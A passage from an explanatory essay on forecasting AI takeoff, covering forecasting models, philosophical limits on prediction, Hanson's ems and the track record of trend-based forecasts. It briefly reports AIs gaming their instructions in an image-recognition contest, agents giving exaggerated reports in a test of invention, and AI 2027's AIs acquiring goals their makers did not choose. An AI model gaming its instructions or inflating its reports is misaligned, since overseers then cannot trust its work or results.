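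Some of these objections also apply to takeoff models. If r stays above 1, the growth equation reaches infinity in a finite time, just as the time-horizon curve does. The objection about missing ranges applies to AI 2027's speed-ups, which are fixed numbers. The problem of rival curves is worse for takeoff, because nobody has measured one, whereas METR had 11 measurements of time horizon. The complaints about RE-Bench and the graph concern only the date of the superhuman coder.

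### Eight inputs instead of 33

In a February 2026 note for METR, Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. One of them, the disputed 10 percent, sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and thought time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value.

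Kwa then built a model with 8 parameters and no time horizon. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AIs can do, which Kwa put at between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026. In the median run, the share reaches 99 percent in 2032. That date depends most on how fast software improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AIs take over more tasks. Kwa thinks both would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036, and concluded that the larger model's results hold up fairly well when the model is simplified.

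This is some reassurance about the dates, though not an independent check, because Kwa took the input ranges partly from other forecasting models. It is less reassuring about takeoff, because the small model does not treat research taste as a separate skill and so leaves out the feedback that drives the fastest takeoffs.

The two models also differ in how they treat the last few tasks. In Kwa's model, AIs get ever closer to doing all the research but never do all of it. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding rises toward 105 percent, a figure Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary, so AIs can eventually do all of it. Under Amdahl's law, this difference matters a great deal. If AIs do 99 percent of the work almost instantly, each hour of human labour yields about 100 times as much work. At 99.9 percent it yields about 1,000 times as much, and at 100 percent people no longer limit the pace. Data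 from 2026, when AIs could do perhaps half of the tasks, can't show which curve is right.

Kwa wanted to test the small model on earlier years but thought this was probably impossible, because the model mainly describes AIs' growing share of AI research, and AIs did very little of it before 2025.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues agreed that time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts, and they gave more weight to how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's simple version of that method put the automated coder 21 months away. If the present speed-up were 1.04, roughly his lower bound, instead of 2, the wait would be about 44 months. If the amount above 1 doubled every three and a half months instead of every five, the wait would be 15 months. The date varies by two and a half years across these guesses, compared with 21 years for the parameter Kwa tested.

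Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when he noticed that coding speed-up, revenue and time horizon all gave him about the same date, but he had guessed the inputs for all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland looked at some. They also say they may still have favoured their existing views without realising it.

### Five years later, with little new data

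The December 2025 revision moved the forecast for the superhuman coder by more than most new evidence could. With every input at its median, the old time-horizon method had given January 2027 if the trend accelerated and September 2028 if it did not. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the larger difference, of five years, as follows:

| Change | Effect on the date |
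|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years later |
| New estimates for inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | About 1 year later |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Including experiment compute in the equations | About 1 year later |

Only about seven months of the five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The largest change came from correcting a mistake in the old model, where AI that doubled the pace of research would make software improve twice as fast forever. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the rate should fall again unless AI's help keeps growing. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of an AI that could speed up today's research a million times. Even that AI would make very little progress if software were already close to its limits.

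The old model also overestimated the contribution of AIs that were only partway to a superhuman coder, and a programming bug caused about half of the error. In the new model, the chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old median date is 9 percent, down from 50 percent, although little in the world had changed.

The mistake about easy improvements did not affect AI 2027's takeoff forecast, because its estimates in human years compared people and AIs on equally hard problems. Takeoff is slower in the new model mainly because the assumption about research taste changed.

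Some newspapers made the change look bigger than it was. They compared 2027, which had been the forecasters' most likely single year, with the new model's output when every input is at its median. The most likely year falls well before the median, the date by which arrival is 50 percent likely, because arrival could come decades later but can't come before the present. Comparing medians with medians, the AI Futures Project reports that between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. New evidence then moved the forecasts earlier. By the AI Futures Project's next update, three months after the revision, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

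### Factors outside the equations

Kokotajlo trusted the new model less for takeoff speeds than for timelines because people understand takeoff poorly and have given it little attention. He did not trust the model much for timelines either, but he trusted no other single method more.

Kokotajlo was not even sure that the model correctly links when a superhuman coder arrives to how fast takeoff is. In its simulations, a fast takeoff tends to follow an early arrival. He suspected that a late arrival might also lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have far more chips by then, and the first methods to work would probably use them inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. More data about the existing inputs would not settle this, because the disagreement is about which equations to use.

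Other doubts concern factors outside the model's equations. The model assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, but good data for long research tasks could prove scarce. Halstead thinks poor judgement or misaligned goals, rather than a lack of technical skill, may eventually stop AIs from replacing human coders.

Lifland adjusts the model's forecasts by hand to account for what it omits. In January 2026 his median for the automated coder was a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. His median for an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out automated chip-making and wider automation of the economy. These adjustments shortened the gap between the two medians by three years.

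Nobody can estimate the effect of a factor they haven't thought of. When Lifland and colleagues added the time needed for training runs in August, they warned that they might have missed other factors like it. Halstead allowed for such omissions by lowering the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, because 70 felt too confident.

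## Is there a reason in principle why no one could foresee the results?

The ranges in takeoff models are wide mostly because the evidence is poor, and better evidence could narrow them. Some critics think no amount of evidence would be enough. Some argue that the fleet's job would be to discover things, and nobody can know a discovery before somebody makes it. Others argue that the fleet would soon lead to minds that people can't understand. Both arguments are much older than the idea of running 50,000 copies of a coder.

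### What we shall know only tomorrow

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked thinkers such as Marx who claimed to have found laws of history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) reconstructs a short argument from the book's preface. Popper argues that human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, and that a science of history that works like physics is therefore impossible.

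Popper thought the claim about scientific knowledge "convincing in itself", because we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow. Someone who could fully describe a future training method would already have it. He admitted that this was not a logical proof, and later published a formal one. A blog post on the book, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes its conclusion that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results" by scientific methods. Roughly, the predictor would have to go through the reasoning that leads to a result, and by then it would already have the result.

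McDonough's example is Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation but couldn't know what people would later learn about farming and birth control. McDonough also points out that people can make a prediction false by acting on it. Capitalists, for example, could read Marx and change their ways to prevent the revolution. A takeoff forecast could likewise turn out false if it led a government to slow AI companies down, which is one reason forecasters often add the condition that nobody slows them down.

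Popper thought some social prediction was possible. Economists, for example, could predict that certain things would happen under certain conditions. A takeoff model also makes a conditional prediction, since it gives a date for superintelligence if the research speed-up and the returns parameter have certain values. But this exception helps forecasters less than it seems to, because Popper's argument still applies to developments that depend on the growth of knowledge, and takeoff consists almost entirely of such developments.

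### The content of discoveries and their rate

Popper's argument is strong against predicting what the fleet would find. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, goes further, arguing that people today can't even list the questions future scientists will ask, because later scientists use concepts that earlier ones lacked. Newton could not have understood quantum physics without learning the science that came in between. Experts also misjudge discoveries that are close. Rescher quotes Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, who thought it "highly improbable" that there was much subatomic energy to tap.

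But Rescher sees no inherent problem in predicting that somebody will make a certain discovery, as long as the forecaster doesn't try to describe it. In his view, forecasts become safer as they become less detailed. If a tree looks about 25 feet tall, we can be fairly sure it is within 5 feet of that and almost certain it is within 10. A forecast that research will speed up has almost no detail, because it gives only the pace of discovery and not what will be discovered. *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?*, a post from a University of Turku research project, objects that arguments like Popper's wrongly assume that the aim is to predict particular discoveries.

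Even Malthus's mistake was about a rate. To avoid it, he needed to know how fast harvests would grow, but not which fertilisers or machines would make them grow. Similarly, the number of solutions in OpenAI's October mathematics results was easier to guess than the proofs.

The rate of progress depends partly on what is discovered, because some discoveries change how fast later ones come. Suppose a year's progress comes from n independent discoveries of the same average size, and the size of each is so uncertain that its standard deviation equals that average. The relative uncertainty of the total is then 1/√n, which is 10 percent for a hundred discoveries and 50 percent for four. With a hundred, someone can forecast the total without knowing anything about the individual discoveries, but with four they would need to know what the discoveries are. If most AI progress comes from a few exceptional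 experiments, as one of the researchers Forethought interviewed believed, forecasting the rate is closer to the case with four discoveries.

Predicting when superintelligence will arrive also requires estimating how much is left to discover. Rescher contrasts this with prospecting for gold, where we can estimate how much remains in the ground because we know the size of the Earth. Nobody knows how much knowledge remains undiscovered. This is a serious objection to figures such as AI 2027's 95 human years for the last step, but it hardly affects an estimate of how fast the AI copies would work on the day they started.

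Popper also insisted that a trend is not a law, because it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that we can never be certain we have considered all of those conditions. Takeoff models account for one obvious change, from human researchers to AIs, but by Jordan's argument their makers can't be certain they have considered all the other conditions that matter.

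Popper's formal proof is about a predictor's own results, so it doesn't apply to human forecasters, who are not part of the fleet. But they are much slower than the fleet and could never work through its reasoning ahead of time, so they need a shortcut. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that starts out showing heads and turns over once a minute. Anyone can say that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing a hundred turns, because the coin follows a simple rule. Logic alone can't settle whether AI research follows any rule simple enough to use in this way.

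### Twelve bounces

Chaos also limits prediction in principle. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about 5, so twelve bounces multiply it by about 244 million (5¹²), which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Predicting one more bounce requires measuring the ball's starting position five times more precisely, so even a much better instrument adds only a few bounces.

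The order of the fleet's discoveries might be chaotic in this way, since a chance result on one day could decide what thousands of copies try the next, but the growth equation is not chaotic. If the stock of research is 1 percent larger at the start than forecasters think, every later level of progress comes about a hundredth of a time unit earlier. For the superhuman AI researcher in AI 2027, that is about two days, whatever the value of r. An error in r matters far more, but people can hope to measure r better. Real research may be more chaotic than the equation, and nobody has tested whether its overall pace is chaotic.

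### A story nobody could write

The second argument comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. After that, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He called this point the Singularity, by analogy with places where a mathematical model breaks down.

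Vinge supports this mainly by comparing it with evolution. Other animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try out actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such trials much faster than ours would be as different from us as we are from other animals. He also cited the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

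Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. According to a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as clever as a character to know exactly what that character would do.

Arbital, an online encyclopaedia with many articles on AI, explains the principle with chess. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the 1990s. If its programmers could have predicted every move it would make, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. To build a program that played better than they did, they had to give up predicting all its moves.

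### Predicting the winner without the moves

They might still be able to predict something. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same next move for both, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

Arbital shows how a forecast of a game's result can contain more information than forecasts of the moves. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue and give odds for each of its possible moves. Another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your odds, so your forecast for any one move is the same for both programs. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect a worse result than you did before the move, because it has probably seen something you missed. You should expect a better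 result if RandomBlue makes the same move, because it has probably blundered.

A company that watched its fleet pursue a bizarre line of research would need to know which of these programs the fleet resembled. A long record of odd choices that worked would answer that question. Today's agents have a mixed record. They have produced strange but valid proofs in mathematics, but also exaggerated reports in Epoch AI's test of invention.

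Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. He says that for this he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. The fleet only partly meets these conditions.

The company would set the fleet's goal, presumably to make better AI, which is much vaguer than checkmate. AIs also sometimes game their instructions, as Claude Fable 5 did in the image-recognition contest. A forecaster who assumed that the fleet would pursue exactly what its managers wanted could be wrong about the outcome as well as the steps.

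The fleet codes at the top level by definition, but its research taste could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. In chess, ratings measure players' strength and can be used to predict their results. By the standard formula, a player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point, so a 400-point lead gives 0.91. These ratings are based on the results of many earlier games, and no fleet has a comparable record.

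The fleet would know a lot about how people build AI, but that doesn't guarantee a route to superintelligence on the chips it has. A passenger heading to an airport at least knows that the airport exists. The forecasters also want to know when the fleet would reach superintelligence. A passenger can estimate an arrival time from the distance and the traffic, but Rescher's argument casts doubt on whether forecasters can know the distance to superintelligence.

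So Yudkowsky's refinement supports the modest forecast that a fleet with good taste and the right goal would improve AI faster than people could, but it doesn't support any particular date.

An AI doesn't have to be smarter than people to surprise them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a less capable AI can be unpredictable if it looks for solutions where people seldom look or relies on facts they don't know. For example, someone in the eleventh century might understand cooling a house with river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. So even if the fleet's coding skill is only human-level, people might not foresee its methods.

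### An argument on a mailing list

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people tended to treat as one: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. He accepted that the first two might be true but doubted the third. He called it a very strong claim because it means that knowledge of the period after superintelligence is impossible to get, not merely that we lack it now. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the transition go well, since nobody could tell which actions would help.

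Bostrom thought a few predictions were fairly safe. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and economic reasoning to apply if several superintelligences competed. He also suggested that a superintelligence's values would determine what the world would look like, so people could predict a lot if they knew what its creators valued. But he added that it might still be hard to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy those values.

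Much of this depends on the AI having the values its makers intended, which Bostrom expected unless they made a serious mistake. Getting those values right now looks like one of the hardest parts. Companies train AIs instead of writing their values in by hand, and the AIs in the AI 2027 scenario end up with goals their makers did not choose. Bostrom's argument still shows that people can say something about what happens after the transition if they know enough about the minds that go through it.

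Hanson disputed both that progress would be so fast and that no one could foresee its results. He argued that smarter engineers do not necessarily make progress accelerate, because they take the easy improvements first. Similarly, schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and each further year brings less benefit. Engineers had used ever better computers for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Hanson also argued that a single gain in thinking speed should produce a single jump in output, not permanently faster growth. This is a case for an r not much above 1 in the growth equation.

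Vinge compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can. He argued that our sciences of mind are mature enough for us to learn a lot about many possible minds, including some more capable than our own. He saw "no sharp horizon", only a gradual decline in how much we can foresee. He worried that the word "unknowable" had stopped clever people from thinking any further, and he asked Vinge to tell them so.

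The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote that calling an event predictable means only that we shouldn't give every outcome the same probability. By that standard, the effects of even a dominant AI are partly predictable, because the laws of physics and the theory of computation rule some outcomes out. But the range of remaining outcomes may be very large. Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about political and economic institutions after such an AI appeared, since people struggle to predict them even in today's society.

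Vinge said he had no decisive answer to Hanson, and that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was confident only of a milder one, that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson was disappointed, and complained that this amounted to little more than saying that superhuman minds would bring big changes.

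In one of his posts to the list, *Singularity*, Hanson argued that his real disagreement with Vinge was about timing. Most people can accept that minds might change beyond recognition in a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. The claim that no one can know what comes after the change doesn't show how long the change would take, which is the question takeoff models address.

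### Faster minds and better ones

It's not clear that Vinge's argument covers the fleet. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. By these definitions the fleet is only weakly superhuman. A top human coder could follow any one piece of its code, given enough time, but there would be too much code for people to keep up with.

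Bostrom later drew a finer distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thought a quality superintelligence could probably directly achieve the most, because some problems may be too hard for any number of lesser minds.

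Vinge's dog example also gives forecasters reason for caution, because the fleet is fast and numerous but superhuman mainly at coding. If good AI research requires a kind of insight that the copies lack, four thousand years of their work might not supply it, and progress could be much slower than the models predict.

In the 1998 exchange, the philosopher Max More considered minds with human abilities and superhuman speed. He wrote that they would still have to run experiments, wait for results and work with slower people. He thought a few of them would make little difference to the world, while millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" but no sudden break with the past. The estimate that the fleet would speed up research about 5 times rests on similar reasoning.

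The obvious reply is that fast workers would soon build better ones. Vinge noted that someone might rewire the dog's mind before speeding it up, and Bostrom argued that each kind of superintelligence could, with enough time, create the others. In the AI 2027 takeoff model's median estimates, AIs that match the best human researchers arrive about four months after the superhuman coder, and AIs far beyond those researchers arrive about four months later. On that timetable, the fleet would be merely fast for only a short time, and Vinge's argument would apply within a year.

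Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the argument to AIs that build their own successors. If the fleet built a system smarter than itself, it could not predict exactly what that system would do, just as Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves. The company therefore could not expect to get such predictions by asking the copies.

But critics who say that nobody can forecast past the fleet, because superintelligence will follow within months, are themselves forecasting takeoff. Their forecast depends on a high research speed-up and a short distance to superintelligence, which are the inputs they say nobody can know. If they are agnostic about those inputs, they have to allow that the fleet might be fast but not superintelligent for ten years. In that case, ordinary reasoning about bottlenecks would apply for those years, before Vinge's argument does.

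Some of that reasoning would apply to better minds too. They would still run on a limited number of chips, and a new chip factory would still take time to build. Knowing these limits helps most in predicting how fast things could go at first, and much less in predicting what a superintelligence would do with the resources it had.

### A thousand years in one

Hanson later wrote the most detailed attempt to predict a world of fast copied workers. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", short for emulations. To make an em, engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and run a model of its cells on a computer. If the scan and the cell models were good enough, the em would behave as that person would, with the same memories, skills and motives. The owner of the hardware could copy the em or speed it up. Unlike ems, the fleet's copies are trained neural networks.

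Hanson assumes that engineers learn to make ems within about a century, before any other kind of AI can do most human jobs, and that an em costs far less to run than a person costs to employ. He also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to improve them much, so ems remain psychologically human, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then works through subjects from wages and cities to friendship and politics. To each he applies what most specialists in the field already believe, and he tries to ignore whether he likes the result.

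His prediction about wages uses ordinary supply and demand. Suppose the hardware, energy and space for one hour of an em's experience cost $1. As long as employers pay more than that, somebody can profit by making another copy. The new copies compete for work until the wage falls to about $1. This is Malthus's argument with copying in place of births. That argument failed for people partly because output grew faster than the population, but a company could copy ems faster than almost any economy could grow.

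Hanson also expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred people. If copies of the best accountant cost no more to run than copies of the second best, few employers will want the second best. Different jobs suit different people, so the ems won't all be copies of one person.

Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human. An em running at twice the speed needs roughly twice as much hardware for half as long, so an hour of its experience costs about the same. This holds over a wide range of speeds, and faster workers finish projects sooner. But everything else seems slow to them. If people can tolerate a delay of a tenth of a second in conversation, an em running a thousand times faster can tolerate a ten-thousandth. Light can make a 30-kilometre round trip in that time, so two ems could talk naturally only if they were within about 15 kilometres of each other.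 This is one reason Hanson expects them to crowd into a few dense cities.

He thinks the economy might double every month or so, because factories could produce workers as well as machines. The era might last only a year or two before some further change ended it, but a typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years.

### What critics said about the ems

Many critics thought that other kinds of AI would come before ems. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 percent. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. This part of the book now looks wrong, because AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies and nobody has emulated a human brain. The book's economic analysis assumed that ems would come first, so it remains untested.

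Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in 2016, doubted that ems would stay so human under such fierce competition. He argued that if a small change made a mind work harder or want less, somebody would make it, and copies of that mind would take over. Hanson answers that brains are tangled, like old software, so people could find useful small adjustments but would struggle to redesign them. He adds that the era would last only a year or two. This second point is weaker than it sounds, because ems doing brain research at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand years to work on the problem.

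Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason University, asked why employers would not copy the humblest and most obedient workaholics. Hanson agreed that ems would work harder than people do today, but said that employers want the most productive workers, who are seldom the meekest. The two economists started from the same assumptions and used the same theory but predicted different societies, which suggests that the theory leaves much undetermined.

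Other readers objected to the number of predictions. If ten independent claims each have an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 11 percent. Hanson never expected everything in the book to be right, but he expected the analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions held. He also argued that one detailed scenario helps people think about others because they can vary it.

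Hanson could go into such detail because his workers are people. Social scientists have studied people for a long time, so a forecaster knows roughly what an em would want, how it would get on with others and when it would need a rest. Nobody knows the fleet's copies that well. Hanson's predictions carry over best when they depend only on cheap copying. The price of AI labour should fall towards the cost of running it, although the owners of chips can charge more while chips are scarce. Copies of a few leading models already do a large share of the world's AI work, much as Hanson's reasoning about the best accountant would suggest. But his method helps little in predicting how the fleet would do its main job, building better minds, because he assumed that nobody in his world could do that quickly.

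## How have forecasts that extend trends fared?

Hanson built the world of the ems from theory, but AI 2027's early chapters mostly extend trends. Anyone can check how past forecasts of that kind turned out.

### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran one of the most thorough tests in *How predictable is technological progress?* They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and products, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible year in the data, they calculated the average rate of decline using only the previous five years, assumed it would continue, and compared the forecast costs with the actual ones. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

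Trends sometimes broke, but they held well enough for forecasts based on them to be useful. Solar modules cost about $1,910 a watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Using the later part of that record, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Experts can do worse than simply extending a trend. For several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

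Errors grow with distance for two reasons. Every year brings surprises, and because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended, the surprises pile up. If they are independent, they partly cancel out, so their total grows with the square root of time. The forecaster also has only a rough estimate of the trend's slope, and that mistake grows in direct proportion to time. For a forecast t years ahead, based on m years of past changes, the typical error is proportional to

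√(t + t²/m)

With five years of past changes, the formula gives 1.1 for a forecast one year ahead and 3.2 for one five years ahead. The errors in the real data grew with distance at about the rate the formula predicts. But they were larger at every distance because good years tended to follow good years, so surprises cancelled out less than independent ones would.

The test makes extending trends look more accurate than it would be in practice, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole history, which nobody could have done at the time. Nuclear power was one of the 13 they dropped, because its cost had gone up.

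### Twenty-five years of surprises in one

Suppose that surprises come from doing research. If the fleet gets through five ordinary years of research in one calendar year, that year also brings five years' worth of surprises, and a one-year forecast is as uncertain as a five-year forecast used to be. The speed-ups of 5 and 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher would then have these effects:

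| Research done in one calendar year | Error, compared with an ordinary one-year forecast | The same, if good years follow good years | The same, if the forecaster knows the trend exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ordinary years | 2.9 times | 3.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 25 ordinary years | 11 times | 15 times | 5 times |

The first two columns of results assume five years of past data. The last column shows that even unlimited data would not bring the error back to normal. Farmer and Lafond also did not test forecasts as far as 25 years ahead.

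These errors are logarithmic, so multiplying an error by some number raises the factor to that power. If one-year forecasts are usually off by a factor of 1.5, an error 2.9 times as large means being off by a factor of 3.2, and one 11 times as large means a factor of about 90.

These figures assume that the number of surprises depends on how much research is done, not on how much time passes. That seems right for failed ideas and unexpected discoveries. But a late chip delivery or a change of government is no more likely in a year when the fleet does more research, so the true figures could be lower.

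It is hard to tell from history which kind of surprise matters more. People also forecast a technology's cost from how much of it companies have produced so far. An earlier comparison that Farmer and Lafond cite found this about as accurate as extending the trend over time. When production grows steadily, the two methods give nearly the same answer. With the fleet, their forecasts would differ, because the amount of research would jump suddenly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested the production method on past data, but assumed that the forecaster already knew future production. For the fleet, the forecaster would need to know the research speed-up in advance.

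In a fast takeoff, it could be very hard to forecast what AIs will be able to do in a year's time, but still possible to forecast roughly when they will reach a fixed level. Technologies that improve faster have larger surprises, and for the fastest ones a typical year's surprise is about four-fifths of a year's progress. If a milestone is 25 ordinary years of progress away, a forecast of its date from five years of data would typically be wrong by about ten years. If AIs did the research 25 times as fast, the error would shrink to about five months. But such a forecast requires knowing the speed-up and how far away the milestone is, and people who build takeoff models have to guess both.

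### Experts over 25 years

We can learn little from most past long-range forecasts. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser found that they were often too vague to judge, that the facts needed to check them could be hard to find, and that forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

An exception is a set of forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored them once 25 years had passed. The forecasters gave the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also gave the chance that various borders would change.

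The researchers used the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. The specialists also beat a formula that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known beforehand. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no real difference. Everyone's forecasts were less accurate further into the future, and accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

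So long-range forecasts can have some value, and how quickly they lose it depends on the subject. The evidence is thin, though. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they had to give probabilities in steps of 10 percent for events that were mostly less likely than that. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI research done by a fleet of AI copies would probably change quickly.

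### How tournaments did on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Four were about AI's scores on well-known tests, and on all four AI did better than most participants had expected. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

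The participants expected machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they did, and green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much better than most individuals' forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula either. This is good evidence for extending trends, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly, where such a formula is bound to do well.

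More recent forecasts of AI progress were also generally too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

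Someone can be right that a trend will continue and still misjudge what AIs will be able to do at a given point on it. In March 2025, Todd expected the main sources of progress to keep working until 2028, and so far they have. But Todd's figures for what this would mean by the end of 2026 were too low.

### From contest problems to open ones

The 2022 tournament's worst miss was its forecast of when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.

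Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents proved their result about the Navier–Stokes equations. Contest scores would have been little help in predicting that. An Olympiad problem already has a solution that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, but nobody knew how long an open problem would take or which answer was right. The trend in contest scores also couldn't be extended to famous open problems, because it stopped at gold and no established scale covered both kinds of problem.

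Forecasters who used a better scale also failed to predict part of what followed. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt relied on METR's time horizons. He thought AIs were unlikely to manage month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability by the start of 2028. He added that full automation of AI research before then would mostly require an advance large enough to break the trend.

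In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that he had underestimated AIs on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected the length of task that AIs completed half the time to be about 4 times longer than on METR's tests, but it was about 20 times longer. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it was a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. The same AIs could therefore handle easily checked tasks 40 to 60 times longer than ordinary company tasks.

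These were programming tasks, but mathematical proofs are also easy to check, which may be part of why mathematics advanced so much faster than people expected. A trend measured on one kind of work can be much too low for another and too high for a third. This matters for forecasts about the fleet because AI research includes both code that a test can check in seconds and judgements that nobody can check for months.

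### Grading AI 2027

In 2021, before AI 2027, Kokotajlo published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten later called a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Not all of it came true; Kokotajlo has since said that AI propaganda proved less effective than he had feared. People also talk about this scenario because it did well, and hardly anyone remembers the ones that failed.

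AI 2027 is a fairer test, because its authors filled it with checkable predictions and later graded them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expressed the results as a pace, where 100 percent means on schedule and 50 percent means half as fast as predicted. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 percent. Some of the individual results were:

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
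|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85 percent by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company's yearly revenue by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
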